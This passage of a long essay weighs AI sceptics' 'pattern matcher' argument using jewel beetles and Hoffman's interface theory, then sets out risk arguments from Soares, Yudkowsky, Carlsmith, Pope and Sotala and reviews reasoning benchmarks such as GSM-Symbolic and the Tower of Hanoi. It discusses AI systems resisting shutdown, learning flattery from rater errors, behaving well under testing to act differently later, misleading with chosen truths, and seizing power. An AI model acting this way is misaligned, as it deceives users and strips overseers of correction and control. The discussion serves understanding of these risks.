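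Hoffman thinks the beetle has a rule of this sort for size. Gwynne told Live Science that males evolved to prefer the largest brown female they can find, since larger females carry more eggs. A stubby is far larger than any beetle, so a male following the rule "bigger is better" should find it irresistible. This is plausible, but the Dongara experiment used only stubbies and did not vary their size. It also did not let males choose between a bottle and a live female, so it cannot establish that they prefer bottles. The male on the orange peel also suggests that an object does not have to be enormous to attract one. The gull experiments are much better evidence than the beetle for supernormal stimuli in general.

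Shortcuts also leave an animal open to exploitation. Hoffman describes *Portia*, a jumping spider with a brain the size of a pinhead, which hunts other spiders. One of its victims, *Jacksonoides queenslandicus*, is so well camouflaged that *Portia* cannot see it unless it moves. When *Portia* smells the victim's silk, it makes a quick vertical leap. The victim's eyes respond to movement, so it turns towards the leap, which gives away its position. By then *Portia* has landed and is keeping still. It waits until the victim looks away, then stalks and bites it.

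Responding to movement usually serves *Jacksonoides* well, but *Portia* exploits it. *Portia*'s own behaviour may also consist of evolved responses to smells and movements, yet it is very dangerous to other spiders. This is a reason to doubt that the beetle proves shortcuts make an animal feeble.

### From beetles to people

Hoffman's main subject is human perception. He argues that evolution favours senses that help an animal reproduce, and that these need not be accurate. The beetles had found females for thousands or perhaps millions of years without an accurate idea of what a female was. Most vision scientists, he says, assume instead that evolution favoured accurate senses, because an animal that sees the world as it is will survive better.

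Hoffman compares perception to a computer's desktop. A text file may appear as a green rectangle in the middle of the screen, but the file itself is not green, rectangular or in the middle of the computer. The icon is useful because it hides the circuits and voltages and lets people get on with their work. In his "interface theory", the objects that people see, and even space and time, are icons of this kind. He says people should take these icons seriously but not literally, and he would still not pick up a rattlesnake, just as he would not carelessly drag a file to the bin.

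He supports the theory with simulated contests between animals that see the world differently. In the simplest, two animals choose among three territories, each with an amount of food and an amount of water between 0 and 100. One animal sees every amount exactly, which takes about 40 bits of information (3 × 2 × log₂ 101 ≈ 39.95). The other sees a territory as green if it has more than a certain amount of food and red otherwise, which takes 3 bits. Taking in information uses energy, so the animal with the cruder view can win.

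That result could merely mean that accuracy takes more resources. Hoffman, in a later handbook chapter also called *The Interface Theory of Perception*, argues that accurate senses can do worse even when they take no more resources. Suppose an animal does well with between 30 and 70 units of water, and suffers from thirst below that range and from flooding above it. (The figures are again invented.) Its senses can have only two states. If they track the amount of water, one state might cover 0 to 49 and the other 50 to 100, and each would include both good and bad places. If they track what is good for the animal, one state can cover 30 to 70 and the other everything else, and the animal will always choose well, though it will not know whether a bad place is too dry or too wet.

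The Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem, which Chetan Prakash proved, generalizes this. It compares a strategy that sees reality as it is with one that tracks only payoffs, where both have n perceptual states. Over all possible ways of assigning payoffs to states of the world, the chance that the payoff strategy drives out the truthful one is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1). This minimum is 78% with 10 perceptual states and 98% with 100.

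The calculation averages over all possible payoffs, most of which would look random, but the payoffs that real animals face may be much more orderly. An animal also uses the same senses for many purposes. If the animal in the example wanted to bathe in the water or cross it, it would need to know how much there was, and its two states would no longer be enough. The more varied an animal's tasks are, the more useful it may be to represent things as they are. The theorem is a good reason to reject the claim that evolution must produce accurate senses, but it does not show that human senses are as detached from reality as Hoffman believes.

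Critics also say that the theory undermines itself. To call the beetle's behaviour a mistake, someone must know that a bottle is not a beetle, so the example seems to require at least one species that sees correctly. Hoffman answers that people see bottles through an interface too. Because it differs from the beetle's, people can notice some errors that a beetle misses, and other species might notice human errors. He also doesn't need a true picture of reality to define an error. In the handbook chapter he calls an illusion a perception that fails to guide useful behaviour, and the male beetle's perception of the bottle fits that definition because mating with it produces no young.

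A harder version of the objection is that Hoffman's argument appears to undermine the theory it relies on. The theory of evolution describes organisms, food and DNA, which are physical objects in space and time, yet Hoffman uses it to conclude that such objects do not exist as we perceive them. He replies that he needs only the abstract core of the theory, in which things vary, some variants do better, and those variants persist. Once people have reached that core, he argues, they can discard the assumptions that led them there.

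This saves the mathematics from contradiction, but the evidence that it applies to humans comes from fossils, genes and animals like the beetle. If none of these is anything like what it seems, it is unclear why anyone should trust the conclusion that human senses evolved by selection.

The comparison with AI depends only on the modest and widely accepted part of Hoffman's view, that selection for success can produce a rule that works in one setting and misfires in another, and that people have such rules too. For example, people see depth in a line drawing of a cube, although the page is flat. Hoffman also quotes a list of common errors from the psychologist Steven Pinker. Many people expect a ball that breaks loose while swinging round a pole to fly off in a spiral, but it leaves in a straight line, apart from the pull of gravity. Many people who are told about a bright young activist judge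 her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People make a similar mistake with Roitblat's sock puzzle, because in most school problems a ratio is needed to find the answer.

### The sceptic's standard applied to people

The reply to the sceptic can now go further than pointing out that people make mistakes too. Scott Alexander's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that the sceptic has confused different levels of optimization, meaning different processes that shape a mind and the mind that results. His comparison looks like this:

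| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Process that produces the learner | Evolution, which favours survival and reproduction | Companies, which seek profit |
| Main way of learning | Predicting the next sensation | Predicting the next token |
| Result | A world model and methods such as carrying the one | Probably a world model and methods too |
| Physical details | Strange geometrical patterns in nerve cells | Strange geometrical patterns in the network |

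A world model is a system's internal representation of how things are arranged and change, which it uses to work out its outputs. In Alexander's example, the best way to predict what somebody near a tiger will see and hear is to know that tigers pounce and bite, and roughly how a heavy body moves through the air. Training that rewards only prediction can therefore produce knowledge of tigers.

Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction, even indirectly. Alexander mentions a monk who takes a vow of celibacy even though evolution shaped his brain to have children. He says a model's training objective is no better a guide to what goes on inside the model.

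Alexander adds a case in which the task really is to predict a token. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, studied how the model predicts where a line of text should break. In Alexander's summary, Claude represents quantities such as its position in the line as helices in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the helices. He admits that he only half understands this, but it is clearly more than noticing that a line break often follows a certain word.

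In *Against LLM Reductionism*, Erich Grunewald objects to labels such as "autocomplete", and his objection applies to this argument. So does Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas's view that pattern matching, in the widest sense, is an ingredient of intelligence. If they are right, calling a system a pattern matcher does not distinguish it from people, who match patterns too.

The reply is a counterexample to the sceptic's argument that fitting a system to data by a blind process cannot produce real thought, and that without real thought there is no serious danger. A blind process also fitted humans to their surroundings, and humans can think and be dangerous. So the fact that such a process made a system does not show that the system is harmless.

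A sceptic can answer that the two processes are not alike. Predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns mainly by predicting its sensations, is influential. But Alexander overstates the case when he says flatly that people are predictors of this kind, because neuroscientists still disagree about how much of the brain the theory explains. Even if the theory is correct, a child predicts the results of her own actions, whereas a language model in its first stage of training predicts text that people wrote. Alexander calls the parallel close but not exact, and accepts that some differences might be important.

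The sceptic can fairly give this answer, but it changes the argument. The sceptic now claims that fitting patterns in text, without a body or the chance to experiment, leaves out something a dangerous system would need, rather than that fitting patterns cannot produce anything dangerous. Bender and Koller, and Melanie Mitchell, make claims about what learning from text leaves out, which need to be tested against what models do. A sceptic about risk must also explain why the missing part would limit the harm a system could do, and not just how closely it resembles a person.

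The reply has limits. Evolution produced both people who can do mathematics and jewel beetles that die on beer bottles, so knowing that a blind process made something tells us very little about how well it will reason. Alexander's comparison shows that a system trained on prediction can have a world model, but his claim that models probably do have one needs separate evidence from inside the models.

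Shared mistakes also prove little, because they can have different causes. Two pupils may give the same wrong answer to a sum, one because she misread a digit and the other because he cannot add. When a person and a model both fail at a puzzle, the person may have taken a shortcut she could have avoided, while the model may have had no other method. "People do that too" is a fair answer to somebody who says that a single silly error proves a lack of intelligence, but it doesn't address how often the errors happen or what the system does next.

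Even close comparisons with human learning can mislead. The online essay *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* gives the example of curriculum learning, in which a system gets easy material before hard material. Children learn this way, so one would expect it to help neural networks a great deal, but the essay's author had not seen a convincing demonstration that it does. Human learning can suggest what to look for in a model, but experiments have to show whether it is there.

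### Beetle or person

The most useful difference between a person and the beetle is that the person notices the mistake and corrects it. Somebody who greets a shop mannequin notices that it does not answer, sees the plastic hands, and stops. She will probably look more carefully at the next one. If a friend had warned her, she might not have made the mistake at all. The beetle also gets plenty of evidence that something is wrong, since the surface is hard, the object never responds, and ants are eating him. None of this made the males near Dongara leave.

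The observations do not establish that the beetle cannot learn. Gwynne and Rentz saw that males stayed on bottles until somebody moved them, but did not report testing whether a male who had been pulled off repeatedly would start to avoid bottles. The beetles found on orange vests in Kalbarri do not show that the species had learned to avoid bottles either. Samille Mitchell reported that bottles had become scarce there, and males following the same rule would settle on whatever else fitted it.

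People do not always correct themselves either. The flat drawing still looks like a cube to someone who knows it is flat, and people who know what sugar does to them keep eating it. But knowledge can change behaviour even when it does not change perception, and a person who knows the drawing is flat will not try to pick the cube up. People can also tell others about a mistake and save thousands of them from repeating it, while a beetle that escapes from a bottle cannot warn other beetles.

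Hoffman's example suggests asking whether an AI model that has followed a false cue will drop it when given contrary evidence, and whether the correction will carry over to a different kind of false cue. Current models resemble the beetle only in part. A model's weights stay fixed during ordinary use, as the beetle's inherited rule does. But the text in front of the model changes, which gives it a way to correct mistakes that the beetle seems to lack. An agent that gets an error message can try a different command, and a user can tell a model that it has misidentified something.

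These corrections may not last. When the conversation ends, the model is as it was before, unless the developers have given it a way to keep notes or they retrain it. Retraining is a little like evolution, in that the change comes from outside the individual, but it is much faster and can correct every copy of a model at once. A false cue in the weights is also present in every copy, just as the same weakness was presumably present in most of the male beetles around Dongara, and developers can train it away only after somebody has noticed it.

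The earlier examples fall on both sides. The skin-cancer network that relied partly on rulers behaved like the beetle, because nothing it saw in use would have led it to ignore them. The Gemini model that translated the nonsense sports story made good use of the few cues it had, which is closer to what a person would do. One model may well resemble a person on some tasks and a beetle on others, so an overall verdict on what it "really" is would not help anyone decide which tasks to trust it with.

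The tasks on which models resemble the beetle support the sceptics' argument less than they might expect. A system that drops a false cue when the evidence changes is likely to be more capable, and people could misuse it for more things. If a system keeps following the cue, it may do harm, and the calculation with the bottles shows that the harm grows the longer it continues. Gwynne and Rentz could end a male beetle's mistake by picking him up, because they knew what a female looked like, could see that he was on a bottle, and were several thousand times his size.

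## The risk researchers' case that competence is enough

Many researchers who worry about AI could grant that models understand nothing and still be just as worried. They have two reasons, which people often confuse. The first, the argument from competence, is that the harm a system can do depends on what it can do, whether or not it understands. The second, the proxy argument, is about control. On this argument, training leaves a system with shortcuts that act as proxies, or stand-ins, for what the designers wanted, and a more powerful system will follow those proxies into situations where they no longer match what the designers wanted. A person can accept the argument from competence and still expect competent AI to be easy to control, so the proxy argument needs its own support.

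### Harm without understanding

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that asking whether machines can think is about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim. A submarine can cross an ocean and sink a ship whether or not we call its movement swimming. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for the ability to do something without understanding it. Termites, for example, build elaborate mounds, although no termite has any idea of the finished mound. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that the danger from AI comes from machines' competence and that consciousness is irrelevant.

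These examples undermine the sceptic's argument that an AI system without some mental quality must also lack dangerous capabilities, but they do not show that any AI system has such capabilities. A sceptic can reply that termites are good at one thing, and that serious harm would take a breadth of skill that only functional understanding provides. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the dispute about measured performance.

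The sceptic also says that a system with no will has no reason to resist people. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the best-known book arguing that advanced AI would kill everyone, answers this in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). He expects dangerous AI systems to "care about outcomes" in a behaviourist sense, and makes no claim about what goes on inside them. For example, if a chess program's opponent blocks one attack, the program finds another, so the opponent does well to treat it as wanting to win.

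Soares says developers are trying to build systems that bring about very specific results over long periods, such as a cancer cure written on a piece of paper. The world is full of surprises, so a system that succeeds at this must keep finding new routes around obstacles. A person who wants to switch it off may be one of those obstacles. This is a good answer to the claim that only desires could produce resistance, but it leaves open whether training could make a system treat human intervention differently from other obstacles.

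### From hoarded nuts to high ratings

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky develop the proxy argument in online material for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The page *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* starts with squirrels. Those that hid a few nuts were slightly more likely to survive the winter and breed in spring, so over many generations hoarding became an instinct. A squirrel could in principle hoard as part of a plan to survive and pass on its genes, but only if its brain had concepts of winter, food and mating. The squirrels' ancestors had to get through the winter before they could evolve such a brain.

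The instinct was much easier to evolve, and it is crude. In the few studies that Yudkowsky and Soares mention, squirrels failed to recover 70% or more of the nuts they hid. Beavers have a similar weakness. They plug holes when they hear running water, and they ignored visible leaks that people had made silent.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in small steps to improve its score, works in much the same way. It strengthens whatever mechanism most easily produces better-scoring behaviour now, even an impulse nobody intended. They give the example of flattery. Developers want models to praise people when praise helps them, but training often reinforced flattering replies, and in Yudkowsky and Soares's view the models ended up with something like a basic drive to flatter. This drive does little harm in ordinary conversation but can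 be disastrous when the user is at risk of psychosis. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as a likely explanation and do not support it with an experiment.

They add that even a system without such impulses could learn the wrong aim, because the training data fit both "be helpful" and "be rated helpful". The problem is worse if raters make mistakes. Suppose people compare 1,000 pairs of responses, and prefer the more helpful one in 950 pairs and a less helpful but more flattering one in the other 50. A model that always chose the more helpful response would agree with the raters 950 times, but one that always chose the response raters preferred would agree all 1,000 times, so training would favour the second model.

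The squirrel's instinct and the raters' mistakes are different problems that need different remedies. A model that has learned a crude rule from good ratings needs more varied training, but if the ratings themselves favour flattery, more training on them will make the flattery worse. The online essay *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* points out that developers do train models to be enjoyable to use, and that flattery serves this aim. To that extent, flattery is weaker evidence that training produces unintended drives, though it is still good evidence that companies can train for the wrong thing.

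Yudkowsky and Soares use human taste to explain how AI could go from flattery to catastrophe. Sweetness was a useful proxy for nutrition when sweet food was scarce and mostly fruit. Then people became clever enough to manufacture food that tastes better than anything in nature and makes them ill, so their greater ability made sweetness a worse guide to nutrition. They expect the same of AI, because a superintelligence would have options that no system had during training. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a trained system stays capable in new conditions but pursues something its designers did not intend. Yudkowsky and Soares think that, at the extreme, the system would reshape the world around aims that look pointless to us, and human extinction would be a side effect.

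Their argument does not depend on today's models being sophisticated. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, which they finished in August 2025, they make a "wild guess" that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model Meta released in 2024, was largely an enormous collection of shallow memorised patterns, with some deeper structures among them. They reason that the model has 126 layers, each performing about four operations in sequence, so it can take only about 500 steps in a row before it produces a token. It can go further by writing out intermediate results and reading them back. They admit that the models of 2025 were harder to call shallow.

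This is close to the sceptics' own description of AI as pattern matching, in the sense of recall and surface rules. Sceptics take that shallowness to mean that a system is weak. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that a superintelligence that developed from such a system could inherit a jumble of badly aimed drives. For that to happen, the drives would have to survive as the system gets smarter, and knowledge can weaken a drive. They concede in a footnote that people's knowledge of nutrition sometimes changes what they eat.

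### Is evolution the right comparison?

Much of this case rests on a comparison with human evolution that critics reject. The usual argument is that evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the success of their genes in their own offspring and their relatives', yet people use contraception, so a process that selects for one thing can produce a mind that wants others. In Zack M. Davis's *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a fictional dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, the pessimist justifies relying on this comparison by saying that evolution is the only example anyone has of an outer optimisation process producing a general intelligence.

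Quintin Pope objects in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) that the example has the wrong structure. Each person starts afresh and learns throughout life from rewards and sensations, so ancient and modern humans are more like two separate training runs than like one model trained on the savannah and then released into a world with contraceptives. Nobody would be surprised if two models trained on different data behaved differently.

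This weakens the inference from human behaviour, but it applies less to animals whose behaviour is largely inherited. If the male jewel beetle's rule for finding females is inborn, as it seems to be, the same rule led males to females in one environment and to bottles in another. People can also change surroundings within a lifetime. Someone who grew up with little sugar may move to a city full of sweets and eat too many, although she will keep learning after she arrives.

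Pope's main target is the "sharp left turn", a predicted leap in AI ability that would leave safety methods behind, just as human ability leapt ahead of evolution. He says the human leap happened because culture preserves some of the learning that, in most species, is lost when an animal dies. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while evolution takes one step per generation. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of that learning, it would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers don't discard learning on that scale, so they have no similar gain to make by starting to preserve it. Pope thinks AI progress could still accelerate suddenly if AI systems took over AI research, but he expects today's safety techniques to mostly keep working if that happens.

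Newer training methods have narrowed this gap somewhat. When a model is scored only on the final answer to a long chain of reasoning, much happens between one piece of feedback and the next, as in an animal's life. But developers can also train on the reasoning itself, which evolution cannot do with an animal's experience, and the model does not start from nothing on each new problem.

Kaj Sotala denies that evolution had a single target. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), he uses the example of England's peppered moths. Birds ate the moths they could see, so selection favoured light moths, then dark ones when factories blackened the cities, then light ones again as the air cleared. He also imagines a breeder who selects for light moths. In his worked example, the light variant of a gene has a fitness of 45 and the dark variant 32.5.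 The breeder was aiming at light moths, and fitness measures how strongly she favoured them, so it would be odd to say that she was aiming at fitness.

On this view, people have stayed fairly close to what evolution selected for. They want sex and children, they look after their children, and they weigh these desires against others. Sotala says that foragers, who find children more of a burden than farmers do, had smaller families long before modern contraception. An AI developer, unlike evolution, can keep selecting for the same thing, so Sotala expects an AI to stick to its training target more closely than people have.

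But a steady target helps only if it is the right one. Sotala's reasoning suggests that if developers steadily select for high ratings, they will get a system that reliably pursues high ratings, which is one of the outcomes Yudkowsky and Soares fear. His argument works better against their claim that training produces strange and unpredictable drives.

Some critics prefer to compare AI training to animal breeding, because breeders choose both the environment and the trait they reward. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* uses the example of dogs, many breeds of which rarely attack people unprompted. The essay argues that AI developers are better placed than dog breeders. They don't have to wait for a lucky mutation, because gradient descent adjusts every weight, and a language model can represent a complicated idea such as "what my developers want". The essay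 also considers how breeding might go wrong, for example if superintelligent dogs replaced humans with more loving owners.

The pessimist in Davis's dialogue gives less fanciful examples. Selecting insects for small populations produced insects that ate larvae, rather than ones that bred less. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced bullies that made their neighbours lay fewer. The optimist replies that a careful breeder could have predicted this, and that AI developers can give far more detailed guidance than a count of eggs, since they train a model on billions of examples of the output they want. The pessimist answers that models seem to behave well because they have been "optimized for seeming-good-to-you". More detailed guidance would not solve that problem if it all came from people who could make the same mistake.

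Yudkowsky and Soares accept that evolution and gradient descent differ, but on their page about the differences they argue that these make matters worse. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, far too little for a complete guide to lying. People also had to seem honest before they were clever enough to know when lying was safe. The simplest way for evolution to make humans look like good friends was to make some of them good friends. Gradient descent has room for vast numbers of conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly talk without friendliness, just as a model can predict what drunk people say without being drunk.

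The same spare capacity can support the critics, because a system that can store more patterns can also store a more detailed idea of honesty. Which of these outcomes training produces depends on gradient descent, and the examples of squirrels and dogs can't settle it. Evolution shows that selection for one thing can produce creatures that want another, but it gives little help in estimating how often AI training will do the same, or how large the mismatch will be.

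Dan Hendrycks makes a different argument from evolution, that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection and so acquire instincts for survival, dominance and gathering resources. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich examine that claim. The proxy argument does not depend on it, since a model could learn a bad proxy without competing with another.

### Must unfamiliar motives be dangerous?

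Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has since joined Anthropic, takes an intermediate position in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He sets out the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in steps. According to that argument, current methods give an AI a tangle of alien drives, meaning ones built on concepts unlike ours. The world such an AI would most like is worthless by human standards. A superintelligent AI would be able to take over and create that world, and would therefore do so.

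Carlsmith finds alien drives plausible but not certain. Models learn from human writing, so they have concepts such as honesty early on, whereas evolution could not make humans desire genetic fitness itself because they had no concept of it. He also thinks pessimists often treat a model's strange behaviour as evidence for their view without counting its good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence against that view.

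Carlsmith's main objection applies even if the drives are alien. He accepts that if an AI with enormous power pursued a slightly wrong goal for the whole future, it could create a world that people would find worthless. But he argues that developers do not have to build an AI they would trust to rule the universe. They can aim for one that follows instructions and refuses certain actions, such as resisting shutdown. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Carlsmith argues that some flaws may be tolerable in a corrigible AI even if they would be unacceptable in the goals of an AI that ruled the universe.

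He imagines one AI that refuses to lie because of the human concept of honesty, and another that acts on "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that matches honesty in every case that comes up in training. The second AI will behave differently in some situations, but it won't necessarily lie in the ones that matter, let alone seize power. Image classifiers are a real example. Someone can alter a picture of a gorilla so that a classifier labels it a school bus, though no person would be fooled. Yet classifiers do reasonably well on many new photographs.

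Errors in a concept would matter more in a search for extremes. A program that sorts photographs needs only a roughly correct concept of a cat, while one that searches for the most catlike image possible may exploit any flaw in that concept. Carlsmith hopes that a refusal to lie would work more like sorting, with the AI rejecting dishonest actions and then choosing among the rest on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action conceivable.

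Carlsmith also disputes that an AI that wants power will try to seize it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that in a large mixture of drives, at least one will be impossible to satisfy, so the AI will always have some use for more resources. Carlsmith replies that it may have stronger reasons to hold back. It might be fairly content as it is, averse to the actions a takeover would require, or likely to fail and lose what it has. A slight interest in power is enough to motivate a takeover only if taking over takes almost no effort or risk, so he wants people to keep it difficult.

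Carlsmith does not think this solves the problem. Developers will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, and these AIs may look for ways round their own rules. For example, an AI that refuses to lie might mislead people with carefully chosen truths. An AI will break a rule that carries too little weight when enough is at stake, but giving the rule too much weight may make the AI too cautious to be useful. An AI could also behave well during testing to get the chance to behave differently later.

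Soares thinks testing has a deeper flaw. Suppose a country tests whether Bob would be a safe dictator by first letting him play dictator of his town. Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up, so his good conduct is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. The first real test of a powerful AI would likewise come when it could take over, and people might not survive a failure.

In a talk about the essay in December 2025, Carlsmith accepted that there may be a first moment of this kind, but said that people can reduce how much changes at that moment. They could test an AI thoroughly at one level of ability, then give it more opportunities without making it smarter. He compared this to getting to know someone well before giving him a dangerous job, and not giving him a mind-altering drug on his first day. Human evolution included no such tests, which could have shown that early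 humans did not value reproduction for its own sake.

Carlsmith concludes that nobody has yet given a good argument for the "fragility of corrigibility", the claim that a small error in an AI's motives would probably lead it to seize power. He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien drives in an AI smarter than people, and wants researchers to find an alternative before anyone has to do so. His objection makes the proxy argument less certain, but the argument is still a serious reason for concern.

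### Scale and correction

The proxy argument supports a conclusion about catastrophe only if the difference between a proxy and the real aim would matter at scale. Flattery does matter somewhat at scale, because a flattering reply usually does little damage but the same model answers a great many people, some of them in crisis. This harm is accidental, whereas loss of control would require a system that could serve its proxy better by avoiding human correction and was skilled enough to do so. A habit of using too many exclamation marks would not lead to this, but a tendency to please users might if the system could manipulate its ratings.

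The argument must also show that correction fails. Developers can retrain a model that flatters people, but they may remove only the flattery they notice. Suppose 100 replies in 1,000 are flattering and reviewers recognise 80 of them (these figures are also invented). If retraining removes exactly those 80, the reviewers will find no flattery in the next 1,000 replies, although 20 will still contain it. Better reviewers would help, and so would keeping some tests out of training and using them only as checks, as Carlsmith suggests. Once a model has trained on every available test, its developers can no longer tell from a perfect score whether the flaw is gone or remains only in situations the tests don't cover.

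## Whether models learn only surface patterns

A model with a perfect score can still be flawed. To check, researchers can change the problems so that recall and surface rules would fail, or examine the numbers inside the model to see how it reaches an answer. The results support the sceptics on some tasks and contradict them on others.

### School problems with the details changed

GSM8K is a public collection of about 8,500 school-level arithmetic word problems, so a model may have seen the problems and their answers in training. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 of the problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. A solver with a general method should do about as well on these 5,000 new problems as on the originals. The 25 models tested generally did worse, which the researchers took as a sign that the models were not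 really reasoning.

The researchers also added remarks that sound relevant but don't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Some models subtracted the five. Remarks like this lowered accuracy by up to 65%, as one would expect if the models were following a surface rule. In most school problems every number matters, and "but five of them" often means "subtract five".

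The evidence from the changed names and numbers is weaker than it first looked. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated that part of the test on 20 of the models and found a statistically significant drop in only eight. A model that does poorly on one version of a problem will probably do poorly on the others too, so their analysis gave each template its own level of difficulty rather than treating its 50 versions as independent pieces of evidence.

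They also noticed that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. When they adjusted for the size of the numbers, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight remaining models. A model that plans a calculation correctly but gets a long multiplication wrong has a real weakness, though a different one from the weakness *GSM-Symbolic* was designed to find.

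The eight models did not all fail in the same way. Microsoft's phi-2 lost its handicap when it could write a short program and have a computer do the arithmetic, so it probably had trouble with calculation. Google's gemma-2b lost its handicap when the format made it list the given quantities first, which suggests that it had trouble keeping track of them. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except that the model was reproducing patterns from its training data.

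The other models may still rely on surface patterns, because with only 100 original problems to compare against, the test could easily miss a small drop. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers also called weights), and none is recent. The retest also left out the irrelevant remarks, which produced the most striking result in 2024. That result is still good evidence that models of the time used surface rules on school problems, but we would need a new test to find out whether current models do.

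### The Tower of Hanoi

Another way to test whether a model has learned a general method or a surface rule is to make a problem longer without changing its rules. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*. The Tower of Hanoi, which became the most famous of the four, has three pegs and a stack of discs with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

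The general method is short. To move n discs, move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disc to its destination, and then move the n − 1 discs on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which comes to 2ⁿ − 1 moves in all. The table also gives the length of a written answer at ten tokens per move, and the chance that somebody who uses the right method but slips once in 200 moves would finish without a mistake. (The slip rate is invented.)

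| Discs | Moves | Tokens | Chance of no slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 86% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost nil |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost nil |

Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which write out long working before they answer. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. Claude solved the five-disc puzzle almost every time, but the models began to fail at seven or eight discs, and with more discs their success rate fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less working, although they had plenty of room left.

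Two other results seem to count against the idea that the models had a general method. When the researchers put the method in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it, the models failed at about the same number of discs as before. The length of a puzzle was also a poor guide to its difficulty. Claude could make more than 100 correct moves with ten discs, but with twelve it made a mistake before the fiftieth move.

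The contrast was greater still with the river-crossing puzzle, in which actors and their agents share a small boat and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless his own agent is there too. Three pairs can cross in 11 moves, but Claude typically broke a rule by about the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web and that the models had therefore seen few worked examples. A solver whose success depends on how many similar examples it has seen sounds very much like the pattern matcher that sceptics describe.

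### Unfair puzzles and real failures

Lawsen (2025) soon replied to the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment he credits mostly to the model Claude Opus. He argued that the models had run into limits on the length of their answers. At ten tokens per move, the solution for thirteen discs takes about 82,000 tokens, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write only 64,000. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short.

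Token limits explain failures on the largest puzzles but not on the ones with eight discs, whose solution takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limits he calculated, and suggests that the models stopped early because they underestimated how many tokens they could produce. Stopping early does not explain the wrong moves. In eight-disc puzzles, the first illegal or mistaken move typically came around move 40 or 50, when the answer was only a few hundred tokens long.

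His other objection invalidated part of the experiment. With a boat for three people, the river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so the original study had marked models down for not solving impossible puzzles. The revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* leaves out those puzzles and all towers of more than twelve discs. Its main result still holds because the models were already failing at three pairs.

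Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached. The model never had to write a long answer, but it still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies of the model working together did worse and struggled from four discs on. The copies mostly kept to the rules but moved the same discs back and forth without getting closer to the solution.

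On solvable river crossings, however, Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. One pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time, which takes 99 crossings out and 98 back. The hardest puzzles for the model had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, where no such routine works. This suggests that the model has more trouble searching for the right moves, even when the solution is short, than repeating one simple routine many times.

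Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for fifteen discs, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate. Many textbooks contain programs for the Tower of Hanoi, so a model could pass this test by recall. Shojaee and colleagues rejected the use of such tools because they wanted to study reasoning. That is reasonable for their purpose, but what a model can do with tools matters more for assessing harm, since an agent that can write and run a program does not need to work out all 32,767 moves itself.

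### A wrong method or a slip of the pen

A person who understands long multiplication may still get a page-long sum wrong. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that something similar happened in Apple's experiment, since the models followed the right plan for many moves before going wrong. They call this a failure of execution, and designed a task to test execution without any planning or puzzle-solving. The model gets a list of common words, each with a number from −99 to 99. It then gets a series of these words, and has to look up each one's number and add it to a running total.

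Nearly all the models tested did the first step almost perfectly. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that had to answer without writing out their working, had a wrong total within 15 rounds in half its attempts. Models that wrote out their working lasted far longer. The reasoning version of GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet 432.

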